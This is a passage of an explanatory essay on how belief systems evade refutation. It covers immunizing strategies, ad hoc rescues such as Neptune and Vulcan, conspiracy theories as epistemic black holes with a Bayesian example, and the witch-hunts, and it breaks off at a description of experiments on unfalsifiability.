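# Immunizing strategies and epistemic black holes: how belief systems evade refutation

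## What are immunizing strategies, and what forms do they take?

An immunizing strategy is an argument that people bring in from outside a belief system to protect it from evidence or criticism. For example, a believer in telepathy might blame a failed experiment on the hostile thoughts of sceptics in the room. A belief system is self-sealing when its defenses can explain away any evidence against it. In 2011 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman sorted immunizing strategies into five types, with examples from areas including astrology, psychoanalysis, alternative medicine and religion.

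Philosophers mostly came to the subject through the demarcation problem, the question of what separates science from pseudoscience. Scientists and pseudoscientists both make excuses when the evidence goes against a theory, and some of the scientists' excuses have turned out to be true. Making excuses is therefore not enough to mark a theory as pseudoscience, and an account of immunizing strategies has to explain what is wrong with the bad excuses without ruling out the good ones.

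### Why a failed prediction refutes so little

Karl Popper gave the best-known answer to the demarcation problem. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled friends who admired Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed "able to explain practically everything" in their fields. Popper came to see this as the theories' main flaw, because a theory that fits whatever happens rules nothing out, so its fit is no evidence for it. He wanted a scientific theory to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it, and he thought best of theories that made highly risky predictions, such as Einstein's theory of relativity.

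The difficulty is that hardly any theory yields a prediction by itself. To get from a general law to something an astronomer can look for, one needs auxiliary hypotheses: side assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and whatever other forces may be at work. The physicist Pierre Duhem drew attention to what follows from this. Write H for the theory under test, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses, and O for the predicted observation. A failed prediction then has this form:

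- If H and A₁, A₂, … Aₙ are all true, then O.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, … Aₙ is false.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish which is false, H or one of the auxiliary hypotheses. Someone who wants to keep H can always blame an auxiliary without breaking any rule of logic.

Astronomers did this in the nineteenth century, and they were right. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables that used Newton's laws to predict the positions of Uranus, but the planet deviated from them. APS News' *September 23, 1846* (2020) explains that the discrepancies could have come from observational error, the Sun's gravity, or an undiscovered planet. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each kept Newton's laws, gave up the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where the missing one should be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle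 and Heinrich d'Arrest pointed a telescope in Berlin at Le Verrier's position, and in less than an hour they found Neptune within one degree of it.

Finding Neptune took some luck. The orbits that Adams and Le Verrier had calculated soon diverge from the real one, and according to ESA's *23 September* (2004), a search a few years earlier or later would have found nothing near the predicted place. Still, people could check the auxiliary hypothesis without relying on Uranus at all. Several astronomers, beginning with Galileo in 1612, had already seen Neptune without recognizing it as a planet, as NASA's *175 Years Ago* notes.

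Mercury's orbit also did not match the calculations, so Le Verrier later proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, or perhaps a belt of asteroids, close to the Sun. Astronomers looked, failed to confirm it, and eventually dropped the idea. The logic was the same as for Neptune, but this time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

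The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who had learned much from Popper, concluded that we should judge research programmes rather than single theories at single moments. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that all theories "are born refuted and die refuted", since every theory faces anomalies from the start. A research programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, which supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new and surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. For instance, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it returned as predicted after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions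 keep failing.

Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society. Instead, living standards rose and the revolution came in Russia, and Marxists explained both only afterwards. Lakatos's criterion for degeneration may be a good one, but he was hardly a neutral judge of Marxism. He had been a Stalinist in Hungary before he fled the country in 1956, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) records that he wanted a criterion that would put Soviet Marxism outside science.

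Lakatos's test is slow, though, because new programmes can take decades to produce a successful prediction and degenerating ones sometimes recover. He therefore did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters kept a public record of its failures. Someone who has to judge a particular excuse today needs a test for the excuse itself.

### When a rescue is ad hoc

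Critics usually call a bad excuse ad hoc, meaning that it was added only to save the theory and has no independent support. Popper's followers, and Popper himself when he was more careful, tried to make this precise by allowing a new auxiliary hypothesis if it could be tested separately and did not reduce the range of observations that the theory ruled out. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that a hypothesis with no known test today may acquire one later. Philosophers still disagree about how to judge the case of the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli postulated in 1930 to rescue the conservation of energy and which physicists took about a quarter of a century to detect.

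In *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, Boudry (2013) sets aside the disputed cases from physics and begins with excuses that almost anybody would recognize as bad. For example, an astrologer whose prediction from a client's date of birth has failed might say that the stars at the moment of conception matter as well. Boudry concludes that such a move is ad hoc if it merely explains away particular anomalies, without offering independent predictions or any other explanatory gain.

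He adds two circumstances that make such a move more suspect. One is the absence of constraints. Hardly anyone knows the moment of their own conception, so the astrologer can use it to excuse any failure. The other is selective use. The astrologer never mentions conception while the predictions from birth dates are succeeding. Freud's reasoning is an example of both. When a patient had not suffered the childhood sexual trauma that his theory required, Freud could appeal to memories of ancient traumas that the patient had supposedly inherited. Yet he explained another patient's neurosis by the lack of a father powerful enough to threaten the boy with castration, overlooking the possibility that the boy had inherited a memory of the threat.

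Neptune passes this test easily, because a planet with a definite mass and orbit pulls on its neighbours by a definite amount, so Le Verrier could not have used it to explain away other anomalies in the solar system. His wish to save Newton's theory does not disqualify the hypothesis, since a hypothesis can suit its author and still be true. On Boudry's account, a strong wish to rescue a theory is a warning sign, because when someone has no good evidence for a move, the wish is the most likely reason they made it. Whether anyone can see the proposed object also matters little. Physicists accept quarks, which nobody can see, because they fit well-established theory, have indirect experimental support and unify a range of data. Vulcan failed partly because nobody could give a good reason why a planet in that position should be invisible from Earth.

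Calling a move "ad hoc" is therefore a judgement that depends on context and that later evidence can overturn. That drawback seems acceptable. Grünbaum's worry about future tests is a reason to keep the judgement provisional, but it does not help the astrologer now.

### Five types of defense

In his doctoral thesis *Here be Dragons*, which includes his paper with Braeckman, Boudry (2011) distinguishes two ways in which a belief system can become more or less invulnerable to argument and evidence. An immunizing strategy is independent of the belief system, and defenders introduce it from outside. An epistemic defense mechanism gives the same protection but is part of the belief system's structure. The difference is partly historical, since an excuse that defenders repeat for long enough can become part of the doctrine. The word "strategy" is not meant to imply that believers are scheming.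 Boudry and Braeckman leave out tricks that can defend any theory, such as cherry-picking data or attacking the messenger, and they do not claim that their list is complete.

Equivocation is the most familiar type. Suppose a horoscope warns of a loss this week. If the reader's wallet disappears, the prediction seems remarkably exact. If not, the reader can still count a wasted afternoon or a lost illusion as the loss. The prediction is impressive when its narrow reading comes true, and at least one of its broader readings is almost certain to. Readers tend to remember the successes and are poor at noticing how little such a prediction claims. People given a bogus personality report will rate it as an accurate description of themselves even when it would fit nearly everybody. Astrology doesn't require this vagueness, so Boudry and Braeckman count it as an immunizing strategy, though a very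 common one.

A claim can also start out precise and become vague once it has failed. The Jehovah's Witnesses expected the Second Coming of Christ in 1873–74. When the date passed, they argued that Christ had returned as an invisible spirit. This kept the original date but left the claim with no consequence that a believer could check.

More skilled defenders switch between a bold claim and a modest one that is easier to defend. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the "motte and bailey" after a type of medieval castle whose occupants lived and worked on open land (the bailey) and withdrew to a stone tower (the motte) under attack. The bailey stands for the bold claim and the motte for the modest one. Boudry and Braeckman find this pattern in the work of Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design. Behe calls a biological system "irreducibly complex" if it breaks down when any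 part is missing, and he infers that natural selection could not have built it step by step. Critics answer that evolution often takes indirect routes and puts old parts to new uses. Behe then retreats to the claim that some systems stop working when they lose a part, which nobody disputes, but later writes as if his larger conclusion still stood. This counts as a defense mechanism because his definition allows both readings from the start.

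Other defenses rely on causes that believers infer only after the event. If a patient recovers after a healer's ritual to drive out an evil spirit, believers conclude that the ritual was genuine. If the patient doesn't recover, they conclude that someone broke a taboo, the materials were wrong, or another spirit interfered. Because they judge whether the ritual was performed properly partly by its outcome, a proper ritual that fails is almost impossible by definition. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard found many such explanations among the Azande of central Africa and called them "secondary elaborations". Similarly, a water diviner reportedly did not count his failures because, he said, his powers were not working at those moments and he had only been guessing.

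Freud's version is more theoretical. He held that healthy people harbour the same repressed wishes as neurotic ones, and he explained why they are not ill by a "quantitative factor", the amount of libido in a person's mental economy. Freud admitted that analysts could not measure it and could "only postulate it after the effects of the illness have manifested themselves". Le Verrier also inferred an unseen cause from its effects, but Galle could use his inference to decide where to point the telescope. An analyst can conclude from the quantitative factor only that those who fell ill must have had too much libido.

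A conspiracy theory's defense against refutation follows from its central claim. If powerful people have staged an event and covered it up, one would expect them to forge documents and bribe witnesses. Believers can then treat evidence for the official account as evidence of a good cover-up, and they can explain both the clues the conspirators left and the ones they erased. Belief systems can explain away their critics in the same way. Freud argued that everyone who judges psychoanalysis has repressions, and that opponents will show the same resistance as patients, disguised as intellectual objections. Some Marxists have similarly dismissed their critics as voices of "bourgeois class consciousness".

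Boudry and Braeckman concede that if Freud's model of the mind were accurate, we would expect resistance of this kind, so it is a real consequence of the theory rather than a debating trick. But a bold theory with thin evidence will attract critics whether it is true or false, so their existence does very little to support it. A critic may also have both a disreputable motive and a sound argument.

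Some defenders change the rules of the debate so that a criticism no longer counts. Alternative therapists, for example, often maintain that every patient is radically unique. A randomized trial compares average results between groups of patients, which would be meaningless if no two patients were alike in any relevant way. One sympathetic account of homeopathy from 1940 described the patient as "not accessible to the method of measuring". Patients do differ, but a trial can allow for that. Researchers could let a homeopath choose a different remedy for each patient, give half of the patients a dummy pill instead, and compare the two groups. And if patients really were radically unique, the therapist's own experience with earlier patients would also give no reason to expect the remedy to work on the next one.

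The last type is the invisible escape clause. Defenders make what looks like a bold claim, then reveal a hidden qualification when it fails. Parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers or "psi", have been especially inventive with these clauses. Some have proposed that sceptical observers give off a negative form of psi, which one author named "catapsi", that cancels out the ordinary kind. The idea is old. Joseph Deleuze, a follower of the eighteenth-century healer Franz Mesmer, advised his colleagues never to magnetize in front of inquisitive persons. Other parapsychologists have described an "error phenomenon", in which mistakes in an experiment stimulate psi and improve the results, and a "decline effect", in which psychics lose their powers as testing goes on. Together, these proposals imply that psi appears when the controls are loose and disappears when they are tight. We would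 expect the same pattern if psi did not exist and the good results came from error and trickery.

Boudry describes notions such as catapsi as too vague to yield new predictions, so they can be used to explain away any null result. Catapsi need not have been ad hoc. A parapsychologist could predict how much one sceptic weakens the psychic effect and, to test this, keep the controls fixed and vary only who is watching.

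The types overlap. Boudry and Braeckman themselves cite Freud's quantitative factor both as a cause he inferred after the event and as an escape clause.

### The theory and its defenders

Almost every example so far describes something people did, such as an astrologer changing the subject or Freud explaining his critics away. Grünbaum objected that such behaviour shows nothing about whether the theory is falsifiable.

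Grünbaum was arguing against Popper, who held that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers", a remark Grünbaum quotes in *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*. In Grünbaum's view, whether a theory is falsifiable depends on what logically follows from it, so the refusal of most Freudians to accept unwelcome evidence does not make Freud's theory unfalsifiable. He thought psychoanalysis was poorly supported, but he told the website Simply Charly that he had avoided calling it a pseudoscience because the boundary between science and pseudoscience is so vague. He cited the philosopher Larry Laudan, who had concluded that philosophers from Plato to Popper had largely failed to find what distinguishes science from other beliefs (Laudan, 1983).

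Laudan made a similar objection about creationism, where it is hard to dispute. The claim that the Earth is six thousand years old is testable, and scientists have tested it and shown it to be false. If some creationists won't admit this, the fault is theirs, and calling the claim unfalsifiable is too lenient because it has already been refuted.

Boudry and Braeckman agree that one should separate a theory from its defenders' evasions where possible, but they reply that it often isn't possible because nobody has the authority to decide where the theory ends. Parapsychology, for example, has no official text. A researcher who blames a null result on the elusiveness of psi may be making an excuse, but many parapsychologists regard that elusiveness as one of their central findings. In Freud's case, the evasions seem to follow from the theory itself. If the mind consists of hidden parts that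 repress, invert and disguise one another's wishes, the theory allows an analyst to read a patient's love as either love or concealed hatred. Boudry (2013) concludes in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* that a philosopher assessing such a doctrine must study how its followers use it as well as its propositions.

This is persuasive about parapsychology and psychoanalysis, where the written doctrine is loose and practice largely determines what the theory claims. It is less persuasive where someone has written down a definite claim, as Boudry more or less grants. He notes that people often call psychoanalysis both unfalsifiable and falsified, which sounds contradictory, and explains that critics can refute particular Freudian hypotheses to the extent that they can isolate them from the rest. This brings him fairly close to Grünbaum's position. The reply also limits critics, because if no one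 has the authority to fix a theory's boundaries, they don't either. Collecting the worst excuses of a doctrine's least careful defenders is therefore not enough to show that the doctrine is unfalsifiable.

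## What is an epistemic black hole, and is belief in hidden agents always unreasonable?

An epistemic black hole is a belief system that posits intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection, so it predicts missing or contrary evidence. *On epistemic black holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2024) describes conspiracy theories as the most obvious examples and also discusses witchcraft beliefs and Freudian psychoanalysis. The philosopher Stephen Law had already used the metaphor in 2011, when he compared irrational belief systems to "intellectual black holes" that unwary truth-seekers fall into and never leave.

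Unlike the astrologer's appeal to the moment of conception, the defenses of such a system are not ad hoc, since real plotters do hide evidence. Brian Keeley made this point in 1999, in one of the papers that started the philosophical literature on conspiracy theories, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, accepts it but worries about how far believers can stretch the expectation of hidden evidence. If they credit the plotters with enough cunning and power, no possible evidence can change their minds.

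### Why plots leave traces

Boudry's argument starts from the asymmetry of causes and effects, the principle that an event usually leaves many independent traces, any few of which are enough to infer it. He takes the principle from the philosophers David Lewis and Carol Cleland, and Cleland used it to explain why the perfect crime is so difficult. A criminal leaves footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and has to remove each of them separately, while a detective needs only a few that the criminal missed. A plot that many people prepare over months should leave far more traces. But traces fade, and even a careless criminal may escape if nobody investigates.

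Both of the main explanations of the attacks of 11 September 2001 involve a conspiracy, which makes them useful to compare. Al-Qaeda tried to hide its preparations, but the CIA and the FBI together had enough information to work out the plan beforehand. They failed to do so largely because they were rivals and would not share it. At about 9:30 on the evening of the attacks, George Tenet, the CIA's director, could already tell the president that al-Qaeda was responsible. Investigators identified every hijacker over the following days and weeks. When Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility in 2004, there was already enough evidence without his confession.

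The rival theory is that the attacks were an "inside job" by the US government or its associates, who brought down the Twin Towers with explosives. Demolition experts say that preparing a large building takes weeks or months, and Boudry thinks the job would have needed at least dozens of people. Thousands of highly motivated believers have looked for evidence but found no document, phone record or confession showing such preparations. The US government has more power to suppress evidence than al-Qaeda had, but it would also have had much more evidence to suppress.

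### How a small plot grows

Small plots are harder to judge because they might leave little evidence behind. A handful of people could have arranged the assassination of John F. Kennedy, for example. Boudry therefore considers how long an investigation has run. Early on, a lack of evidence counts for very little against a conspiracy theory, because nobody has searched properly yet. The first accusations about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair turned out to be true, although people dismissed them at the time.

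As the search goes on, believers can either accept that a diligent investigation would have found something by now or suppose that the investigators are part of the cover-up. But a plot that includes the investigators is larger and should have left more traces. If those are missing too, believers need a still larger plot, run by even cleverer people. For example, the theory that Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy on someone's orders starts with only a few plotters. To explain why the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, blamed Oswald alone, believers may have to add the commission to the plot, and then whoever has kept the commission's secret since.

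Believers can also take a refutation as further evidence of a conspiracy. In 1921, *The Times* showed that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a supposed record of a Jewish plot to rule the world, was a forgery. Many admirers of the *Protocols* attributed the exposure to a Jewish campaign to discredit a leaked document.

Boudry concludes, as a rule of thumb, that a conspiracy hypothesis is unfounded if its defenders can save it from refutation only by making the plotters "preternaturally intelligent and powerful". He adds that the rule applies more strongly in open societies. A dictatorship can silence witnesses and sabotage inquiries, so a lack of evidence there is less informative than in a country with a free press.

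The regress doesn't always follow, because investigators can miss a plot without joining it. They may defer to their superiors, see only part of the evidence, or prefer not to look. Boudry himself allows that the Warren Commission might merely have ignored a plot for political reasons, which would add no new plotters. But this explanation helps a believer less as the decades pass, because journalists and historians with strong reasons to expose the plot would also have to have missed it.

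### What an empty search shows

We can use Bayes' theorem to quantify the argument. Suppose that, before anyone investigates, there is a 10% chance that a plot lies behind some event, made up of a 9% chance of ordinary plotters and a 1% chance of perfect concealers. Ordinary plotters leave no findable trace one time in ten, and perfect concealers never leave one. If there is no plot, a search always finds nothing.

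Investigators now search and find nothing. To update, we multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance that a search would find nothing if that hypothesis is true. We then divide each product by the sum of the products, which is 91.9%.

| Hypothesis | Before the search | Chance of an empty search | Product | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 90% | 100% | 90.0% | 97.9% |
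| Ordinary plotters | 9% | 10% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Perfect concealers | 1% | 100% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The chance of a plot has fallen from 10% to about 2.1%, and perfect concealers account for just over half of that. So absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, as Boudry points out, if the search would probably have found something. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, the chance of a plot falls to about 1.2%, and perfect concealers account for more than nine-tenths of it. People who still believe in a plot after many honest searches are defending little more than the possibility of perfect concealers, which is the situation Boudry's rule of thumb describes.

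However many searches fail, the chance of a plot never falls below about 1.1%. An empty search is certain if the plotters are perfect concealers and equally certain if there is no plot, so the odds between those two hypotheses stay at 1 to 90. Silence is neutral between them. (The perfect concealers' share rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, only because the ordinary plotters have lost most of theirs.)

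But an empty search cannot support the plot here, even though believers are right that we should expect to find nothing. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and if there is no plot, the probability of finding nothing is already 100%.

Keeley described conspiracy theories as the only theories for which people treat contrary evidence as evidence in favour. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, finds it hard to imagine a case where they would be right to do so. Missing evidence can support belief in a plot. A gap of one crucial month in an otherwise complete archive is more likely if someone removed the papers. But the gap is then a trace of tampering, which is different from finding no evidence at all.

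### Plots that nobody discovered

The weak point in this calculation is the 1%. Someone who began with 9% for perfect concealers and 1% for ordinary plotters would still think a plot was about 9% likely after the empty search. How do we know which starting point is better?

History is of limited help because we know only about the plots that failed or came out afterwards. Popper thought that conspiracies hardly ever turn out as the conspirators intend, but he could not have counted the ones that went perfectly. The philosopher Lee Basham argues that a competent conspiracy would leave no evidence, that we cannot rule such conspiracies out, and that we should therefore be agnostic about them. Boudry admits that answering Basham by appealing to the asymmetry of causes and effects could beg the question, since it assumes that nobody is clever enough to erase all the traces of a large plot.

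Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, has a better reply. Apart from the fate of past plots, we know that people are careless and indiscreet, and that they often stand to gain by betraying their partners. The conspiracies we do know about also show how conspiracies get exposed. And someone who can't rule out a hidden plot can still think it much less likely than its absence, as with the odds of 1 to 90, rather than treat it as an even bet.

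The argument from human indiscretion works best against claims of large plots that have to stay secret for decades. It gives much less reason to think we would have heard about an agreement that two people made one afternoon and never spoke of again.

### A recipe for conspiracy theories

Boudry thinks that conspiracy theories are also far too easy to produce. He gives a recipe that he expects to work for any historical event, which comes down to this:

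1. Take the official account and call it a cover story. If it already involves a conspiracy, put a second conspiracy behind the first.
2. Collect unanswered questions and apparent contradictions. Every account has some, and a well-documented event offers more of them.
3. Find someone powerful who benefited, or could have.
4. Explain missing evidence as concealment and contrary evidence as fabrication.
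5. Dismiss critics as accomplices or dupes.

People have even reinterpreted Watergate, a real conspiracy with a cover-up, as a different conspiracy. In one version, Nixon was innocent and his enemies staged the affair to remove him from office.

The recipe leaves the choice of culprit fairly open, so people can devise incompatible theories about the same event. In a 2013 Gallup poll that Boudry cites, 61% of Americans said that Oswald had not acted alone. Asked who else was behind the Kennedy assassination, 13% named the Mafia, 13% the federal government, 7% the CIA, 5% Cuba or Fidel Castro, and 3% each Vice-President Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union and the Ku Klux Klan. If the Mafia could have planted the evidence against the CIA, and vice versa, it is hard to see what would settle the matter. Boudry and Hofhuis regard this arbitrariness as the most important problem with epistemic black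 holes. In documented conspiracies, by contrast, independent lines of evidence usually point to the same people.

But a poll can't show that the rival theories are equally good. Respondents may have been guessing, and people disagree about ordinary unsolved crimes too. Boudry also moves too quickly from the claim that many theories would fit the evidence to the claim that it supports them equally. A Mafia plot and a Klan plot may both be compatible with the evidence even though one was much more plausible to begin with. An epistemic black hole stops new evidence from changing that order. If both groups are perfect concealers, an empty search leaves the odds between them unchanged, so believers can rank the suspects only by what they thought before they looked.

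Boudry uses Bayes' theorem once more to defend the phrase "that's just a conspiracy theory". Every major event now attracts such theories, whether or not there was a plot, so their existence is almost no evidence either way. He concludes that if someone calls the next terrorist attack a staged "false flag" operation, we may be sceptical before we look at the evidence. The scepticism seems reasonable, but this calculation leaves the probability of a plot roughly where it started, so the scepticism has to come from how improbable the plot was in the first place. It is very improbable that a government would stage a terrorist attack with paid actors, but much less improbable that a company would hide bad results from a drug trial, and people call that a conspiracy theory too.

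### Should we distrust the whole class?

Generalists hold that conspiracy theories share defects that justify suspicion of the whole class, while particularists hold that we must judge each theory on its own evidence. Particularists usually count any explanation that involves a conspiracy as a conspiracy theory, including the al-Qaeda explanation of 9/11. Boudry agrees that nobody could sensibly distrust all of those. He defends a moderate generalism about a narrower class, roughly the unofficial theories people usually mean by the phrase, and he openly builds the defects into his definition.

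Particularism still seems to be the dominant view among philosophers, according to the programme of the AAP philosophy conference (2026). Hagen (2022), who defends it, maintains in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* that arguments in the spirit of generalism have failed. Part of the dispute is about what "conspiracy theory" means, and Boudry and Napolitano (2023) have since tried to separate that from the question of when it is reasonable to believe in a conspiracy.

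Particularists have a good objection to Boudry's rule of thumb. If "preternaturally intelligent and powerful" means something close to superhuman, the rule is sound but may apply to few theories. If the phrase only means rich and well connected, the rule applies to many more theories but no longer gives us a reason to reject them. The FBI's secret campaign against political activists, COINTELPRO, and the CIA's mind-control experiments, MK-Ultra, were both real, and neither needed superhuman plotters. Boudry believes that almost all popular conspiracy theories break his rule, but he supports this with a few famous cases rather than a survey. The objection doesn't refute the rule, but to apply it we have to work out what a particular theory requires of its plotters, which is more or less what particularists recommend.

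Napolitano looks for the defect in how a person holds the belief. In her sense, someone has a conspiracy theory only if they use the supposed plot to dismiss any contrary evidence they might normally encounter. The same claim can therefore be a conspiracy theory for one believer and not for another. For example, someone who thinks drug companies are hiding the healing powers of acupuncture, but changes their mind when acupuncture fails to cure their flu, does not have a conspiracy theory in Napolitano's sense.

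She argues that it is never rational to hold a belief about a conspiracy in this self-sealing way. Suppose someone believes only that 9/11 was a plot and that the people behind it are hiding the truth. This belief is so unspecific that hardly any evidence could count against it, and for the same reason it explains very little. Now suppose they say that officials had an incendiary called nano-thermite planted in the towers' steel beams. Others can check how much residue there should be and whether anyone could have brought in enough of the material unnoticed. When the results count against the theory, the believer can add the laboratory or the press to the plot, but nothing in the original theory gave a reason to suspect them. Keeley was right that it is not ad hoc to expect some concealment, but particular excuses can still be ad hoc.

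It also matters whether a believer had reason to distrust her critics before they contradicted her. Napolitano imagines Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are covering it up. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors and journalists, she may be rational to discount what they tell her. But if she starts to distrust them only because they contradict her, she is using the theory to shield itself from counterevidence.

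Believers sometimes have independent reasons to suspect hidden agents. After Kennedy's death, the pathologist James Humes burned the first draft of his autopsy notes, and the FBI agent James Hosty destroyed a note Oswald had left at his office. These facts make it more likely that someone had something to hide. They are weaker evidence of a plot to kill the president, since an FBI embarrassed at having failed to stop Oswald would also have wanted his note to disappear.

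Napolitano's account explains what is wrong with a closed mind, but it gives little guidance to someone who has just met a new theory and has no fixed attitude to it. Noordhof's "sub-category generalism" is more useful there. He identifies four features, any of which makes it wrong to believe a conspiracy theory unless there is enough evidence to outweigh them:

- It contradicts a well-supported official account.
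- It contradicts most of the relevant experts, provided that they reached their views independently.
- Its defenders adjust it to neutralize contrary evidence and never test the adjustments.
- It explains events by motives and abilities that its defenders can assign almost at will.

The last of these is familiar from gossip. We can nearly always find a motive that would explain what an acquaintance did, though most of us know not to be sure it's the right one. Conspiracy theorists find motives in the same way for people they have never met.

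Noordhof doesn't claim that a theory with these features is false, and he drops the first feature where a government controls who counts as an expert. Official accounts can mislead in freer countries too. *Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) argues that people can fake official backing well enough to fool both experts and the public, and that we should therefore be particularists about official explanations too. This is a reason to check where an official account comes from, but not yet a reason to believe any particular rival.

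Some particularists have come close to Noordhof's position. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, grants that certain conspiracy theories have features that justify suspicion. According to Noordhof, Dentith uses these features to decide which theories to investigate first, and thinks that only an investigation can show that we should not believe one. Noordhof thinks we should not believe such a theory until someone has produced the evidence. He seems to be right on this point, and his view need not prevent an investigation. The reporters who pursued Watergate, for example, did not have to believe in a White House conspiracy to start investigating.

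## Why do self-sealing beliefs spread, and how closed to evidence are believers?

In *How Convenient!* (2012), Boudry and Braeckman argue that many belief systems such as creationism are robust because they give believers a ready explanation for whatever goes wrong. Systems like this tend to outlast their rivals without anyone planning it. Sceptics, by contrast, often assume that such belief systems are fragile and that only stupidity keeps them going.

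### Why believers want excuses

Creationists go to surprising lengths to work out how all the animals fitted into Noah's Ark and whether Cain married his own sister. They would have no need to do this if their faith were blind. Boudry and Braeckman explain the effort by citing the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in 1990 that people come to believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. Most of us like to think of ourselves as fair-minded, so we need reasons that let us keep what other psychologists have called an "illusion of objectivity".

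Thomas Gilovich found in 1983 that people who bet on sports remember their losses better than their wins, because they go back over the losses looking for ways to count them as near wins. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more faults in the study it disliked. Both sides considered the unwelcome evidence and, if anything, read it more carefully.

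People need excuses for a belief more when they have more to lose by giving it up. Someone who privately suspects she is psychic can test herself and quietly drop the idea if she fails, but someone who has already given readings to friends has a reputation to protect. Intelligence may not help much, since clever people are better at inventing excuses. Believers don't have to invent any if their doctrine already contains good ones.

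### Excuses that nobody designed

Suppose a religious group's prophecy fails. Its members may suggest several explanations, all in good faith. They forget the weak ones and repeat the most convincing, which becomes part of the doctrine. Groups that find no convincing explanation tend to break up. After many such failures, most of the surviving doctrines will have good defenses, even if no one set out to build them.

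Resistance to refutation is only one influence on whether a doctrine spreads. Boudry and Braeckman suggest that conspiracy theories also hold our attention because our minds are quick to detect hidden agents and danger. Too many defenses can even make a doctrine hard to remember or pass on.

Scientists want to protect their ideas too, but as Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014) point out in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, a scientist's rivals are happy to test the hypotheses that the scientist would rather leave alone. A pseudoscience mainly has to appeal to its followers and look scientific. Even so, evidence can lead people to abandon one. Major European universities once taught phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull, and it has now almost disappeared.

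Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis have worked out the selection argument in most detail for the European witch-hunts, in which tens of thousands of people died between about 1430 and 1750. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *'Viral' Hunts?*, describe how several older fears gradually merged into a single doctrine, whose parts worked together remarkably well:

- Witches acted in secret, so nobody expected to find ordinary evidence.
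- Because witchcraft was so hard to prove, courts treated it as an exceptional crime and dropped the normal limits on torture. Torture produced confessions.
- Witches met at "sabbaths" to receive the Devil's instructions, so every suspect could name others.
- They flew to the sabbaths, so the others might live a long way off.

Around 1590, the witch hunts in and around the German city of Trier grew larger than any before. Inquisitors in earlier trials had usually settled for up to 20 names from a suspect, but one suspect in this region gave 60. Hundreds of people burned at the stake, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself.

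The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought this system "too well designed" to be an accident, and argued that the rich used it to turn the anger of the poor away from themselves. Historians now mostly reject explanations of this kind. The persecutors' documents show real fear and no hidden plan, their victims included members of the elite, and they rarely obtained the property of the people they executed. Hofhuis and Boudry propose instead that new variants of the belief kept appearing, and that those that happened to produce more accusations spread further. Belief in the sabbath meant that a trial that might otherwise have ended with one execution could lead to dozens more, and every confession seemed to confirm the doctrine.

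This explains well how a doctrine can look designed when nobody designed it. But the lawyers who relaxed the limits on torture presumably knew what they were doing, so individual steps may have been deliberate. The case also supports the 2012 argument only in part. On this account, the sabbath and night flight spread because they multiplied accusations rather than because they were hard to refute. And the hunts eventually stopped, although nobody had shown that a secret sect of witches could not exist.

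### Are the excuses sincere?

Sceptics often suspect that believers secretly know their beliefs are false. Psychics avoid controlled tests, and people who say they believe in telepathy still use the telephone. When a gunman wounded Pope John Paul II in 1981, the pope had surgery, though he also trusted Our Lady of Fátima to help him recover.

Boudry and Braeckman reply that selection can produce the same behaviour in sincere people. A psychic who agrees to a fair test will probably fail it in front of his followers and may lose them. One who has picked up a reason to think such tests inappropriate can keep practising, even if he never considered why the reason was useful. Selection also applies to magic in war, since an army that used spells instead of spears would not have survived for anthropologists to study.

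Some believers change their minds when they test themselves properly. The James Randi Educational Foundation, which offered a million dollars for a demonstration of paranormal powers, asked applicants to try a private experiment first, and many never came back. According to Randi, those who took the official test and failed always had an explanation.

None of this rules out fraud. The psychic Uri Geller and the faith healer Peter Popoff were both caught cheating more than once. But a convenient excuse is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest believers would end up with convenient excuses too.

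### Can believers be moved?

A doctrine can have an answer to every objection, and its believers may still find the answers unconvincing or lose interest. We can tell whether a doctrine is self-sealing by reading it and reasoning about what it says, but finding out whether its believers can change their minds takes experiments and case studies. These suggest that believers are more open to persuasion than one might expect.

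The best evidence that people retreat to untestable claims comes from four experiments by Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, published as *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2015). Friesen gives the total number of participants as 575. Two of the experiments looked at how testability affects conviction:

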